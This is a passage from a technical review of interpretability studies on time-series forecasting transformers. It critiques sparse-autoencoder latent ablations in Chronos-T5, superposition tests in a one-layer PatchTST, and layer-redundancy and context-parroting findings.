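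Mishra removed 64 latents one at a time at each of the three encoder points, using 256 windows and four samples per forecast. In a larger run at block 23, Mishra removed 200 latents one at a time, using 1,024 windows and eight samples per forecast. In a separate experiment, Mishra removed latents cumulatively, one, then two, then four, and so on.

| Encoder block | Single removals | Median rise in CRPS | Mean rise | Largest rise | CRPS over the cumulative removals |
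|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 5.15 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 3.73 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 single-latent removals made the forecast worse. Mishra took this as proof that every tested latent holds information that the model uses and cannot recover from the other latents. The largest effects were at block 11, where many of the labelled latents are marked "level shift up", so Mishra described the middle of the encoder as a hub for detecting change.

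### Why every removal raised the error

The larger run at block 23 is hard to reconcile with this. Each of the 200 removals raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, but the cumulative error went from 3.59 to 3.58. If every latent supplied something that the others could not, removing all 200 should raise the error far more than removing one. If the increases added up, the total rise would be 474.

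Removing one latent appears to do all the harm, and removing 199 more adds nothing. Redundancy between latents can't explain this, because removing either of two latents that carry the same information would do little harm, while removing both would do a lot.

The reconstruction error offers a simpler explanation. Each single removal replaces the original activation with a decoded one, so it changes two things at once. Write *C*(·) for the forecast error that results from an activation. Mishra measured

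$$C(\hat{\mathbf x}-z_j\mathbf w_j)-C(\mathbf x)=\underbrace{C(\hat{\mathbf x})-C(\mathbf x)}_{\text{cost of the reconstruction}}+\underbrace{C(\hat{\mathbf x}-z_j\mathbf w_j)-C(\hat{\mathbf x})}_{\text{cost of losing latent }j}.$$

The first part is the same for every latent in a layer. If it is about 2.37 at block 23, removing any latent there raises the error by about 2.37. The effects of the individual latents are then in the second decimal place, and some may be negative.

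This would also explain the flat cumulative curve. The curve's first checkpoint comes after one removal, when the reconstruction is already in place, so the error it adds is in every point and cancels out when the points are compared. Removing 200 latents also removes little of the reconstruction. Only 64 of the 8,192 latents are active at any token, so 200 latents of average use would include only one or two active ones.

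The explanation implies that the unmodified model's error is about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, which can be roughly checked at block 11. The cumulative curve there starts at 2.61, which is 1.39 above the implied error and close to the median increase of 1.26 from removing a single latent. Block 5 fits less well. Its curve starts at 7.05, far above what the median removal would give, so the first latent removed there would have to be one of the more damaging ones. The three starting values still suggest that the curves don't begin with the unmodified model, because its error should be about the same whichever layer is about to be altered.

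### The missing run

Running the model with the reconstruction in place and no latent removed would show how much of the damage the reconstruction causes. Mishra reports no such run, so that share can only be inferred from the published figures.

Running a model on an autoencoder's reconstruction is a standard test. Gao and colleagues substituted their autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-4 and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Even when the autoencoder had 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. On another common scale, where 0% is the damage from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no damage, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. A degradation of 2.37 at one layer of Chronos-T5, with a dictionary 2,000 times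 smaller than the one used for GPT-4, would not be surprising.

In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) used the right comparison for a time series model. They trained autoencoders on PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, and defined a latent's effect as the error without that latent minus the error with the full reconstruction. This is the second part of the formula above. They also ran a control without the reconstruction, in which they subtracted *z_j***w**_j from the original activation. If both methods give a similar effect, the effect probably comes from the latent.

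Liu and Xie also measured how much the reconstruction alone changes the forecast, relative to the forecast's variance. To reduce this change, they trained their autoencoder for two more epochs to preserve PatchTST's forecasts as well as its activations. On three ETT datasets, their full method, which also uses separate dictionaries for different variables, changed the forecast 4 to 26% less than the best of four other designs.

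A researcher would need to run Chronos-T5 in four ways on the same windows: unmodified, with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, with the reconstruction without latent *j*, and with the original activation without latent *j*. Chronos-T5 samples its forecasts, so all four runs should use the same random numbers. Otherwise, differences between samples could hide effects of a few hundredths.

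### Do the middle layers detect change?

The error added by the reconstruction cannot explain the largest effects at blocks 5 and 11. Removing latent 4616 at block 11 raised the error by 38.61, about 30 times the median for that layer. Even after subtracting a common reconstruction error of 1 or 2, removing some latents there raises the error far more than removing others. The ranking is less certain because it comes entirely from the smaller runs.

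The results for block 23 show how unreliable a smaller run can be. In the run with 64 removals, the median rise was 2.98 and the largest was 11.65. In the run with 200, no rise exceeded 2.44, so more than half of the first run's results were larger than any in the second. Yet the 200 latents probably include the original 64, because Mishra chose latents by the length of their dictionary vectors. The larger run used eight times as many sampled forecasts, which would normally reduce random variation by a factor of about 2.8, but the spread fell by a factor of 69. The two runs must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in how they handled random numbers. Mishra's abstract also presents as a finding the improvement from 3.62 to 2.73 in the smaller cumulative experiment, but this improvement did not appear in the larger one.

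The results within block 11 also conflict. Removing latent 4616 alone raised the CRPS by 38.61, but removing 64 latents together brought it only to 25.32. Both experiments used the same ranking, so latent 4616 should be among the 64. If so, removing the other 63 as well made the forecast considerably better than removing latent 4616 alone. Latents that partly cancel each other could produce this. If one adds 10 units along some direction and another subtracts 9, removing the first shifts the activation by 10 units, while removing both shifts it by 1. The large effect of the single removal would then come from an imbalance that ordinary inputs never produce.

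The size of the effect also suggests general disruption. A model that lost only its ability to detect level shifts should still forecast windows without a shift about as well as before. The average error over 256 windows was 30 times the implied normal value, which looks more like a complete failure to forecast. A direct test would compare the increase in error on windows with and without a shift.

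The evidence that these latents detect change comes from their labels. Mishra reports the damage from ablating latents for each layer but doesn't break it down by label, so the published figures don't show whether the latents whose ablation does the damage at block 11 are the ones labelled as level shifts.

| | Block 5 | Block 11 | Block 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 4.8% | 23.3% | 54.0% |
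| Labelled latents | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Level shift up | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 |
| Level shift down | 46 | under 10 | 210 |
| Trend up | 48 | 220 | 228 |
| Trend down | 11 | 16 | 89 |
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 |
| High frequency | 97 | 91 | 668 |
| Noise | 32 | 413 | 315 |

Block 23 has slightly more latents for upward shifts than block 11, but block 11 stands out because upward shifts make up almost half of its labels and seasonality only 2%. Block 11 has over a thousand latents for upward shifts and fewer than ten for downward ones, although a model that detects changes in level should detect drops too. The imbalance could arise because the latents respond to high values, which occur after an upward shift and towards the end of a rising trend. That would also fit the count of 220 latents for rising trends and 16 for falling ones. Such latents would be unsurprising in Chronos-T5,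 where each token stands for one range of values.

Across all six points, 82.8% of the latents have no label. At the three encoder points, the share of labelled latents is close to the share of active ones. A latent that never activates can't correlate with anything, so many of the unlabelled latents may be dead. In that case, nearly every latent in use received a label, and very few fell below the threshold. Mishra argues that block 23 has the richest set of concepts, but it may only have the most latents in use.

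### Latents in networks that never learned anything

A label should also depend on what the network learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

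To score a latent, Heap and colleagues had a language model read passages where the latent was active and write a short explanation. The same model then used the explanation to judge which tokens had been marked correctly in a set of passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents from the random copies scored about as well as latents from the trained one. As a further control, they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance.

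The latents from trained and random models did differ in what activated them. In the random models, most responded to only one word or a few. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as they would if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores often fail to reveal the difference, not that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They suggest that random networks score so well because language already consists of many rare features and random layers largely preserve that structure.

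Time series may behave differently. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They point out that useful chess concepts need not be rare, and the same could be true of trends or daily cycles. But even a random Chronos-T5 network would give each range of values its own recognisable input, so latents that respond to high values could get the label "level shift up" even if the network had learned nothing.

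The control is to randomise the weights of Chronos-T5, train the same kind of autoencoder on its activations, and label the latents with the same signals and threshold. If a random copy also has a thousand latents for upward shifts at block 11, the label describes the input rather than anything the model learned in training. The method of randomising also matters. *When, Not How Much* built its random forecasters with each model's default starting weights. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the true starting weights did, so matching the mean and variance is the stricter control.

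Random networks cannot serve as a control for removing latents, because their forecasts are already useless, but a researcher can randomise part of the autoencoder instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping some components at or near their random starting values. One version kept its dictionary vectors fixed. The best of these restricted versions came close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them when the researchers edited specific facts through the latents (0.73 against 0.72). If removing latents from a random dictionary damaged Chronos-T5's forecasts in the same pattern, Mishra's results would provide little evidence about the learned latents.

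Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and checked how many the autoencoders found. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, it found 43%, and three other designs found only 7 to 9%, though all four still explained about 71% of the variance. The missing features were nearly all rare. In a forecasting model, rare features could include those for sensor faults and sudden crashes, the events a user might most want explained.

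### Other forecasters and clinical models

Two further studies report sparse features in pretrained forecasters. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* reports that its sparse features align with coherent temporal patterns, so a researcher can identify those patterns from the features. Alignment alone doesn't show that the forecast depends on the features.

*TimeSAE* examines MOMENT-1-large and adds a causal test. Its autoencoder keeps 99.9% of the latents inactive and explains 79% of the variance in the activations. Increasing a latent's strength shifts the forecast in a predictable, linear way, which the study takes as confirmation that the model represents features as directions. But small changes to a network usually have nearly linear effects, whatever their direction. If *f* turns activations into forecasts and *J* is its matrix of derivatives,

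$$f(\mathbf h+\lambda\mathbf w)\approx f(\mathbf h)+\lambda J\mathbf w$$

for small λ and any vector **w**. Random vectors of the same length would therefore be a necessary control. The shift would have to stay linear over a larger range for the learned latents than for the random ones, or change one property of the forecast and leave the rest alone. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, use the same name for a different method, which explains the predictions of black-box models.

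*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies autoencoders to five kinds of model that predict death, readmission or a long stay. The models use hospital records from a patient's first 48 hours of intensive care, with more than 130 variables such as blood pressure and drug doses. An ordinary latent may activate at one isolated measurement, whereas a clinician thinks of an episode, such as several hours of falling blood pressure and rising lactate. Yeo and colleagues therefore limited each of 1,280 latents to a few variables and up to four bell-shaped windows in time, called islands. A second network, trained separately, selects the islands that matter most for each patient's prediction.

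In their main causal test, Yeo and colleagues changed the patient's record rather than the model's activations. They replaced each measurement that the selected islands pointed to with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, ran the original model again, and recorded how much its prediction changed. This run uses no reconstruction, so reconstruction error cannot inflate the effect. In four of the five models, the prediction changed 16 to 56% more than with the next-best method. In the fifth, STraTS, the average change was 0.016, compared with 0.071 for the best competitor. They attribute this to the way STraTS mixes information from different variables.

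They also removed latents in order of importance and in random order, and removing them in order of importance did more damage. Both sequences used the same reconstruction, so its error cannot explain the difference. This control matters because the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.91 with the original activations, which leaves 17 to 31% of the squared length unexplained even after the best possible rescaling.

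The tests give weaker evidence that the islands describe how the models treat time. Removing the temporal windows hardly changed the main causal score, while removing the restriction to a few variables cut it by 58 to 75%. The windows and the grouping by organ system mainly make the latents easier to interpret, and training directly rewards latents that stay within one organ system.

A language model wrote the labels from typical patients' data, and clinicians found them plausible, rating a sample of 30 between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average. When a language model and a panel of four clinicians compared written explanations, both preferred the clinical reasoning in those based on islands. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, the islands were no longer clearly better than an ordinary map of important measurements.

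## Superposition in a small forecasting transformer

Mishra assumed superposition in Chronos-T5 but did not test whether the model stores more features than it has dimensions. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested this in a small version of PatchTST and found no sign of strong superposition. Yıldırım concludes that a transformer can do well on the standard forecasting benchmarks without superposition, which would help explain why simple linear models also do well on them.

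### Three features in two dimensions

The test relies on a prediction from a toy model by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses a list of features **x** into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

$$\mathbf h=W\mathbf x,\qquad \mathbf x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf h+\mathbf b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

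Suppose there are two dimensions and three features, each either 0 or 1. The network can give the features three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −½. With **b** = 0, there are three cases:

- If only the first feature is on, the readings before the ReLU are (1, −½, −½). The ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right.
- If the first two are on, the readings are (½, ½, −1), and the output is (½, ½, 0). Both features come out at half strength.
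- If all three are on, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

The arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together. If each is on independently with probability *p*, the expected squared error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, which has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Superposition has the lower error when *p* is below one third. At *p* = 0.05 its error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for dropping a feature, but at *p* = 0.5 its error is more than twice that of dropping a feature.

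Superposition requires the ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose we train an autoencoder without an offset on these two-dimensional activations. With one latent, half the number of dimensions, it can capture only one of the three features. With two, it still misses one, because latents can't be negative and the third direction points away from the other two. With eight, four times the number of dimensions, it can capture all three. If a model's forecast depends on all three features, replacing its activations with the reconstruction should harm the forecast much less with eight latents than with one.

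### A one-layer PatchTST

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, which cuts each variable's series into patches and forecasts it separately, using the same weights for all variables. The published results that Yıldırım compares against come from three-layer models tuned for each dataset. Yıldırım's version has one layer and uses mostly the same hyperparameters across datasets. It reads 336 time steps in overlapping patches of 16. The residual stream has only 16 dimensions for five of the eight datasets and at most 128, for Electricity. The feed-forward layer is twice as wide as the residual stream. Yıldırım trained a model for each dataset at four forecast lengths from 96 to 720 steps, which gives 32 settings.

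Across the 28 settings with a published result, the average gap between the one-layer models' squared errors and the published ones is 3.5%. The one-layer models' errors are within 3% of the published ones on Weather and Electricity, but 5 to 8% higher on Traffic and 5 to 16% higher on ETTh2, one of the electricity transformer datasets. Yıldırım thinks the larger gaps probably come from the lack of tuning rather than the missing layers. Tuning a one-layer model could confirm this.

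Yıldırım then trained autoencoders on the feed-forward layer's activations, with 0.5, 1 and 4 times as many latents as the layer has units. The largest autoencoder always reconstructed the activations more accurately than the smallest, with about half the error in some settings. But when Yıldırım ran the forecaster with the reconstructions in place of the original activations, the forecast errors with the smallest and largest autoencoders differed by only 0.214% on average.

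In a second test, Yıldırım multiplied the ten latents with the highest total activation by five. This changed the forecasts by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the data, and by 0.061 at most.

### How much the layer contributes

A reconstruction can't make the forecasts much worse if the layer hardly affects them. Yıldırım measured the layer's contribution by setting all its activations to zero. The paper gives the median rise in forecast error as 6.8%, although the 32 values in its table have a median of 5.8%. The rise was 131% on Electricity at 96 steps, but it was at most 8.3% in the 16 settings from the four ETT datasets, with a median below 2%. Half of the settings behind the 0.214% average therefore come from models whose forecasts barely depend on the layer.

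A fairer measure is the damage from the reconstruction divided by the damage from zeroing the layer. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the share of the layer's contribution that the reconstruction keeps.

| Dataset and forecast length | Rise in error, layer zeroed | Rise, 0.5× dictionary | Rise, 4× dictionary | Share kept, 0.5× | Share kept, 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 131.4% | 3.28% | 2.89% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
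| Electricity, 720 | 25.4% | 1.99% | 1.71% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Weather, 96 | 55.2% | 0.42% | 0.23% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Traffic, 336 | 12.3% | 2.99% | 1.23% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Traffic, 720 | 5.0% | 1.78% | 1.10% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| ETTm1, 336 | 1.7% | 0.14% | 0.39% | 91.8% | 77.1% |

The best evidence for Yıldırım's conclusion is Electricity at 96 steps, where the layer matters a great deal and 128 latents preserve its contribution almost as well as 1,024. But on Traffic, the larger dictionary keeps about 14 percentage points more of the layer's contribution at the two longest forecast lengths, as we would expect if the layer used superposition. ETTm1 shows the opposite pattern, but its shares are unreliable because the layer contributes so little there. Yıldırım also trained each model with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much such small differences would vary between training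 runs.

Another possible explanation for the Traffic result is that the larger dictionary left fewer patches with no active latent. At 336 steps, the smaller dictionary averaged only 0.3 active latents per patch, compared with 1.6 for the larger one. At least 70% of patches therefore had no active latent in the smaller dictionary, and the autoencoder returned the same fixed vector for all of them. TopK autoencoders would remove this difference by activating the same number of latents per patch in both dictionaries.

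The comparison also lacks a baseline that replaces every activation vector with the layer's average. The mostly inactive dictionary raised the forecast error by only 3%, so this replacement might raise it little more. If so, zeroing the layer overstates how much its varying activations contribute, and the reconstructions preserve a smaller share of that contribution than the table suggests.

### What the other tests measure

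Amplifying latents tests whether they affect the forecast, not whether they share dimensions. In the three-feature example, strengthening one feature changes the output whether or not its direction overlaps with the others. The choice of latents is also a problem, because the ten with the highest total activation are probably among the least likely to be in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that superposition starts with the less important features, while the most important keep their own dimensions for longer.

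The effect in some windows may also be much larger than the average of 0.031. If a latent were active in one window out of 20 and moved the forecast by 0.6 in that window, its average effect would be 0.03. On the Electricity dataset, the average shift was between 0.045 and 0.061, about a fifth of the model's average absolute error.

Yıldırım expected many of the extra latents in the largest dictionary to be active if the model used superposition, so a high share of dead latents would be evidence against superposition. Only three of the 32 settings, all on Traffic, had many dead latents (55 to 66%), though the abstract describes large parts of these dictionaries as inactive. In the other 29, the share was 7% or lower. Even on Traffic, at least 262 latents were active at some point, which is more than the layer's 192 units.

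These counts favour superposition by Yıldırım's criterion, but they are weak evidence. A latent counted as active if it exceeded a tiny threshold even once in the whole test set, and an autoencoder with spare latents can split one feature into several. Yıldırım acknowledges that activity alone doesn't show whether the model uses superposition and relies on the other two tests.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, show how much such counts depend on the sparsity penalty. They measured superposition by first computing each latent's share *p_i* of the total activation, and then the number of effective features,

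$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Three equally active features give *F* = 3. If they share two dimensions, the ratio of features to dimensions is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models that compressed 20 known features into 5 neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the superposition visible in the weights.

Bereska and colleagues also varied the size of the autoencoder's dictionary from 0.5 to 16 times the layer's width in networks trained on parity puzzles, where the task limits the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of effective features levelled off with a penalty of 0.1 or more, but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01 as the autoencoder split features into fragments. With a penalty of 10, the features disappeared.

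Yıldırım also used a penalty of 0.01, but the same penalty can be weak in one network and strong in another. In Yıldırım's models, it left an average of about ten latents or fewer active per patch. Yıldırım also tried penalties from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and at the lowest, the larger Electricity dictionary had 176 active latents per patch. But the paper reports only the number of active latents for these runs, not the forecast errors, so they can't show that dictionary size remains unimportant when more latents are active.

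Yıldırım examined only the feed-forward layer, not the attention outputs or the residual stream, and argues that finding no superposition in the network's widest part is evidence about the whole network. This inference is weak because superposition is least needed in the widest part. The residual stream is half as wide, so features may have to overlap there even if they don't in the feed-forward layer.

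### Linear forecasters on the same benchmarks

The results may be flat because the benchmarks require so few features that the model can represent them without overlap, or because the features overlap in a way that the tests miss. Linear forecasters help to assess the first explanation because they have no hidden units in which features could overlap.

In 2023 Zeng and colleagues reported that simple linear models matched or beat many transformers on these benchmarks. Their best-known model, DLinear, splits a series into a moving average and a remainder, then forecasts each with its own matrix. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that the split adds nothing to what the model can express. If *D* is the matrix that computes the moving average, the forecast is, apart from a constant,

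$$B(\mathbf x-D\mathbf x)+C D\mathbf x=(B-BD+CD)\,\mathbf x,$$

which is a single matrix times the input. DLinear is therefore ordinary linear regression, and the best weights for the training data come from a formula.

Toner and Darlow's regression with instance normalisation had a lower error than Yıldırım's one-layer PatchTST in 29 of the 32 settings. The regression may have had an advantage, since Toner and Darlow used 720 steps of history in their worked example while Yıldırım used 336. Even so, the regression alone shows that competitive forecasts on these benchmarks don't require superposition. The autoencoders were needed only to find out whether this transformer uses it.

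Linear models do well on benchmarks partly because each one handles a single dataset with one sampling rate. If every series is hourly, one fixed matrix can copy the value from 24 steps back. *FreqLite* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis that similarly attributes the success of linear forecasters to their ability to capture periodicity, along with normalisation and treating each variable separately. A foundation model has to handle hourly, weekly and monthly series with the same weights, so it must first identify which cycle is present. Each period occurs in only some of the series, so features representing periods are sparse, which makes them good candidates for superposition.

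A linear model's success doesn't always mean that the task is simple. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), which tested temperature forecasting from other variables, a linear model had a squared error of 0.52 on the test set, and a standard transformer had 1.44. The transformer's error on the validation data was only 0.53, so it failed to generalise. The task may contain structure that the transformer didn't learn in a form that carried over.

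Nonlinear models sometimes forecast better than linear ones. In one comparison in *XLinear* (2026), DLinear's error was about 24% higher than that of a newer nonlinear model. On Traffic, the published three-layer PatchTST's error was 3 to 5% lower than that of Toner and Darlow's regression, which beat Yıldırım's one-layer model. The three-layer model may have learned something about Traffic that the other two did not capture, and that Yıldırım's autoencoders therefore could not have found in the one-layer model.

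A model could lack superposition even if its task has many features, because features that are active on most inputs interfere with each other when they share dimensions. Bereska and colleagues tested transformers that sort or reverse short sequences and found no more effective features than dimensions. When they compressed the models further, performance collapsed. They suggest this is because the features in these tasks are active on nearly every input. Forecasting could be similar, since every window of the imaginary city's electricity demand has a daily cycle with some phase and amplitude.

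### Low-rank embeddings and flow-of-ranks

Research on how many dimensions time series transformers use also seems to support the first reading. In *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of time series models have much lower numerical rank than those of a language model. Numerical rank is roughly the number of directions along which a set of vectors varies appreciably. The matrices that compute attention queries also stayed at low rank in Chronos as the model became wider, whereas in T5, a language model with the same architecture, their rank grew almost in proportion to the width.

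Yu and colleagues then compressed the attention matrices to 23.7% of their original size by discarding the weakest directions. Chronos's error on new datasets rose by 1 to 3%, depending on the measure, while T5's log perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse, rose by 65%.

However, rank counts dimensions rather than features. The activations in the three-feature example have rank 2 but hold three features. A low rank leaves less room for separate directions, so a model that needs many sparse features would be more likely to overlap them.

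Yu and colleagues also stress that the low rank comes from the embedding, not from the simplicity of any particular series. A linear embedding of 16-value patches has a rank of at most 16. The residual stream in Yıldırım's ETT models also has 16 dimensions, so a whole patch fits into it without loss.

The number of directions can increase in later layers, which Yu and colleagues call flow-of-ranks. Attention and other nonlinear steps mix the input in ways that strengthen previously weak directions. According to their bound for a single attention layer with *h* heads, the *k*-th strongest direction can become about as strong as the (*k*/*h*)-th was before. With eight heads, ten strong directions could become roughly 80. Yu and colleagues observed rank growing with depth in the attention matrices of Chronos, Moirai and two other forecasters.

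Yıldırım's model has only one attention layer, so there is little opportunity for such growth. Even if this model needs no superposition, later layers of a 24-layer model could hold many more features. Rank can't show whether those layers hold more features than dimensions.

### Data with more features than dimensions

To test whether Yıldırım's method can detect superposition, researchers could train a forecaster on series that require it. The series could contain 64 pulse shapes, each 16 steps long, aligned with a patch, and followed by its own response 96 steps later. Each shape would appear in fewer than 1% of patches. No linear map from a patch's 16 values could produce 64 arbitrary responses, because the shapes can't all be linearly independent.

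The model could be a one-layer PatchTST with 16 dimensions in the residual stream and 32 feed-forward units. To predict the responses accurately, it would have to distinguish 64 features with 32 units, so if it gave each feature its own direction, some directions would have to overlap. A second model, trained on only eight shapes, could give each shape a direction that doesn't overlap with the others.

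The dictionary test should give different results for the two models. The 0.5× dictionary has 16 latents and the 4× dictionary has 128. With 64 shapes, the larger dictionary should preserve the forecasts much better, while with eight shapes the two should perform about equally. If the results were flat for both models, the test could not detect superposition, and the flat benchmark results would be uninformative.

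If the test passed this control, the next models to examine would be a three-layer PatchTST trained on Traffic and a foundation model such as Chronos-2 run on series with many different sampling rates. Researchers would need to test the residual stream as well as the feed-forward layers, keep the number of active latents equal across dictionary sizes, and include a run with average activations. If larger dictionaries helped in these models but not on ETT, that would support the view that some benchmarks don't require superposition. If they helped in the residual stream of Yıldırım's own ETT models, the original test would have missed superposition because it didn't examine the residual stream.

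## Redundant layers and copying heads in five pretrained forecasters

Yıldırım's one-layer models often forecast almost as well with their feed-forward layer switched off. Bao and colleagues found that much larger pretrained models also lose little accuracy when parts are missing. They removed layers, attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) from TimesFM 2.5, Toto 1.0, Moirai 1.1, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-T5, and concluded that the middle layers of all five are partly redundant. They also traced copying in Chronos-T5 to a few attention heads. Redundancy makes claims like this one about copying harder to test, because removing a part that the model uses may have no measurable effect.

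### Removing whole layers

Bao and colleagues removed a layer by setting everything it adds to the residual stream to zero, so the vectors pass through unchanged. They then compared forecasts with and without the layer using Spearman distance, which is 1 minus the rank correlation. The first and last layers mattered most and the middle layers least. But rank correlation only compares the order of the forecast values. If removing a layer halved every swing in the forecast of the imaginary city's demand and left the peaks at the same hours, the distance would be zero.

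They therefore also measured forecast error on GIFT-Eval, using the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's error by that of a simple forecast that repeats past values. In TimesFM 2.5, removing all 16 heads of layer 10 barely changed the error on nearly every dataset, while removing the heads of layer 0 raised it by at least 25% on almost all of them. Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half its MLPs, but Toto and TimesFM were far more sensitive to losing theirs.

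Chronos-T5 was too slow for the full benchmark, so Bao and colleagues scored it on simulated chaotic systems instead. The sizes of its results therefore can't be compared with those of the other four models. The pattern also depends on the component. In the 12-layer Toto, the heads easiest to remove were in layer 2 and the last three layers, not in the middle.

### Reading a forecast from each layer

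Direct logit attribution shows what a model would forecast if it stopped early, by feeding the residual stream after some layer straight into the output stage. In Chronos-T5, that stage turns the residual stream into probabilities over bins. Bao and colleagues did this after every layer of the decoder. Early layers produced several competing continuations, some of which did not connect to the end of the input. The middle layers spread the probability over more bins, and the last layer narrowed it to one forecast. On 117 windows from chaotic systems, forecasts read from the middle layers did not improve from one layer to the next.

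This method can underestimate how good a layer's forecast is, because the output stage was trained only on the last layer's vectors. A middle layer could hold a good forecast along directions that the output stage doesn't use, and later layers could then convert it into a form that the output stage does use. Training a separate linear readout for each layer would show whether the information is there. The removal experiments don't have this weakness, and the two methods agree for Chronos-T5.

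Bao and colleagues also cite their "entropic rank" as evidence of redundancy, but it seems to suggest the opposite. This rank measures how many different directions the heads of a layer write in: it is 1 if all heads write along the same direction and 12 if twelve heads write in perpendicular ones. It was higher in the middle layers, so the heads there are less alike than elsewhere and aren't copies of one another, though they may contribute little.

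### Similar layers in MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai

Wiliński and colleagues looked for redundancy by comparing layers' activations with CKA, the similarity score that van Sprang and colleagues built into their Autoformer. In the large versions of MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai, neighbouring layers formed blocks with very similar activations. The blocks in a large model could not be predicted from those in a smaller one of the same family.

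High similarity is partly built into the architecture, because each layer only adds to what the previous layer passed on. Suppose the activations vary along one direction with variance 1, and a layer adds an entirely new feature along a second direction with variance *v*. The linear version of CKA between the layer's input and output is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v^2}}.$$

For *v* = 0.1 this is 0.995. The layer has computed something new, but on a heat map it would look like a duplicate of the previous layer.

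Pruning is a better test. Wiliński and colleagues kept the first and last layers of each block and skipped those in between, so a block of five layers shrank to two. They pruned every block in MOMENT-Large, fine-tuned the pruned model, and compared its squared forecast error with that of the unpruned model.

| Dataset | Whole model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.385 | 0.388 |
| ETTh2 | 0.287 | 0.296 |
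| ETTm1 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| ETTm2 | 0.171 | 0.173 |
| ILI (influenza) | 3.260 | 2.981 |
| Weather | 0.153 | 0.152 |

The pruned model used less than half the memory, which is a practical advantage. But we can learn less from the pruned model about how the original works, because fine-tuning can train the remaining layers to do what the removed ones did. Without fine-tuning, skipping a single block lowered the error at filling in missing values on five of nine datasets, but some other ways of pruning made the model considerably worse.

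### Context parroting, step by step

A forecaster that copies from its input needs very little machinery. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote the procedure down as an algorithm after noticing that Chronos often forecast chaotic systems this way. Take these 13 readings:

9, 11, 15, 20, 13, 8, 10, 14, 19, 12, 9, 11, 14

The algorithm takes the last few values, here three (9, 11, 14), and measures their distance from every earlier stretch of three that doesn't overlap them.

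| Earlier stretch | Squared distance | Value that came next |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 11, 15 | 1 | 20 |
| 11, 15, 20 | 56 | 13 |
| 15, 20, 13 | 118 | 8 |
| 20, 13, 8 | 161 | 10 |
| 13, 8, 10 | 41 | 14 |
| 8, 10, 14 | 2 | 19 |
| 10, 14, 19 | 35 | 12 |
| 14, 19, 12 | 93 | 9 |

The first stretch is closest, so the algorithm forecasts the values that followed it: 20, 13, 8, 10, 14, 19, 12, 9, 11, 14. If the forecast has to be longer, it starts again from 20. The algorithm has no parameters to train, and the user chooses only the length of the stretch.

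Zhang and Gilpin compared parroting with six foundation models, including Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0 and Moirai 2.0, on 135 simulated chaotic systems. Each model was given 512 points and forecast the next 300. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, here by about 22,000-fold over 300 points, so no method could forecast the later points accurately. Parroting had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the overall shape of the system's motion, with about a millionth of the computation Chronos used.

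The margin was smaller on other data. This table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps for parroting and for the best of the six models.

| Data | Parroting | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) |
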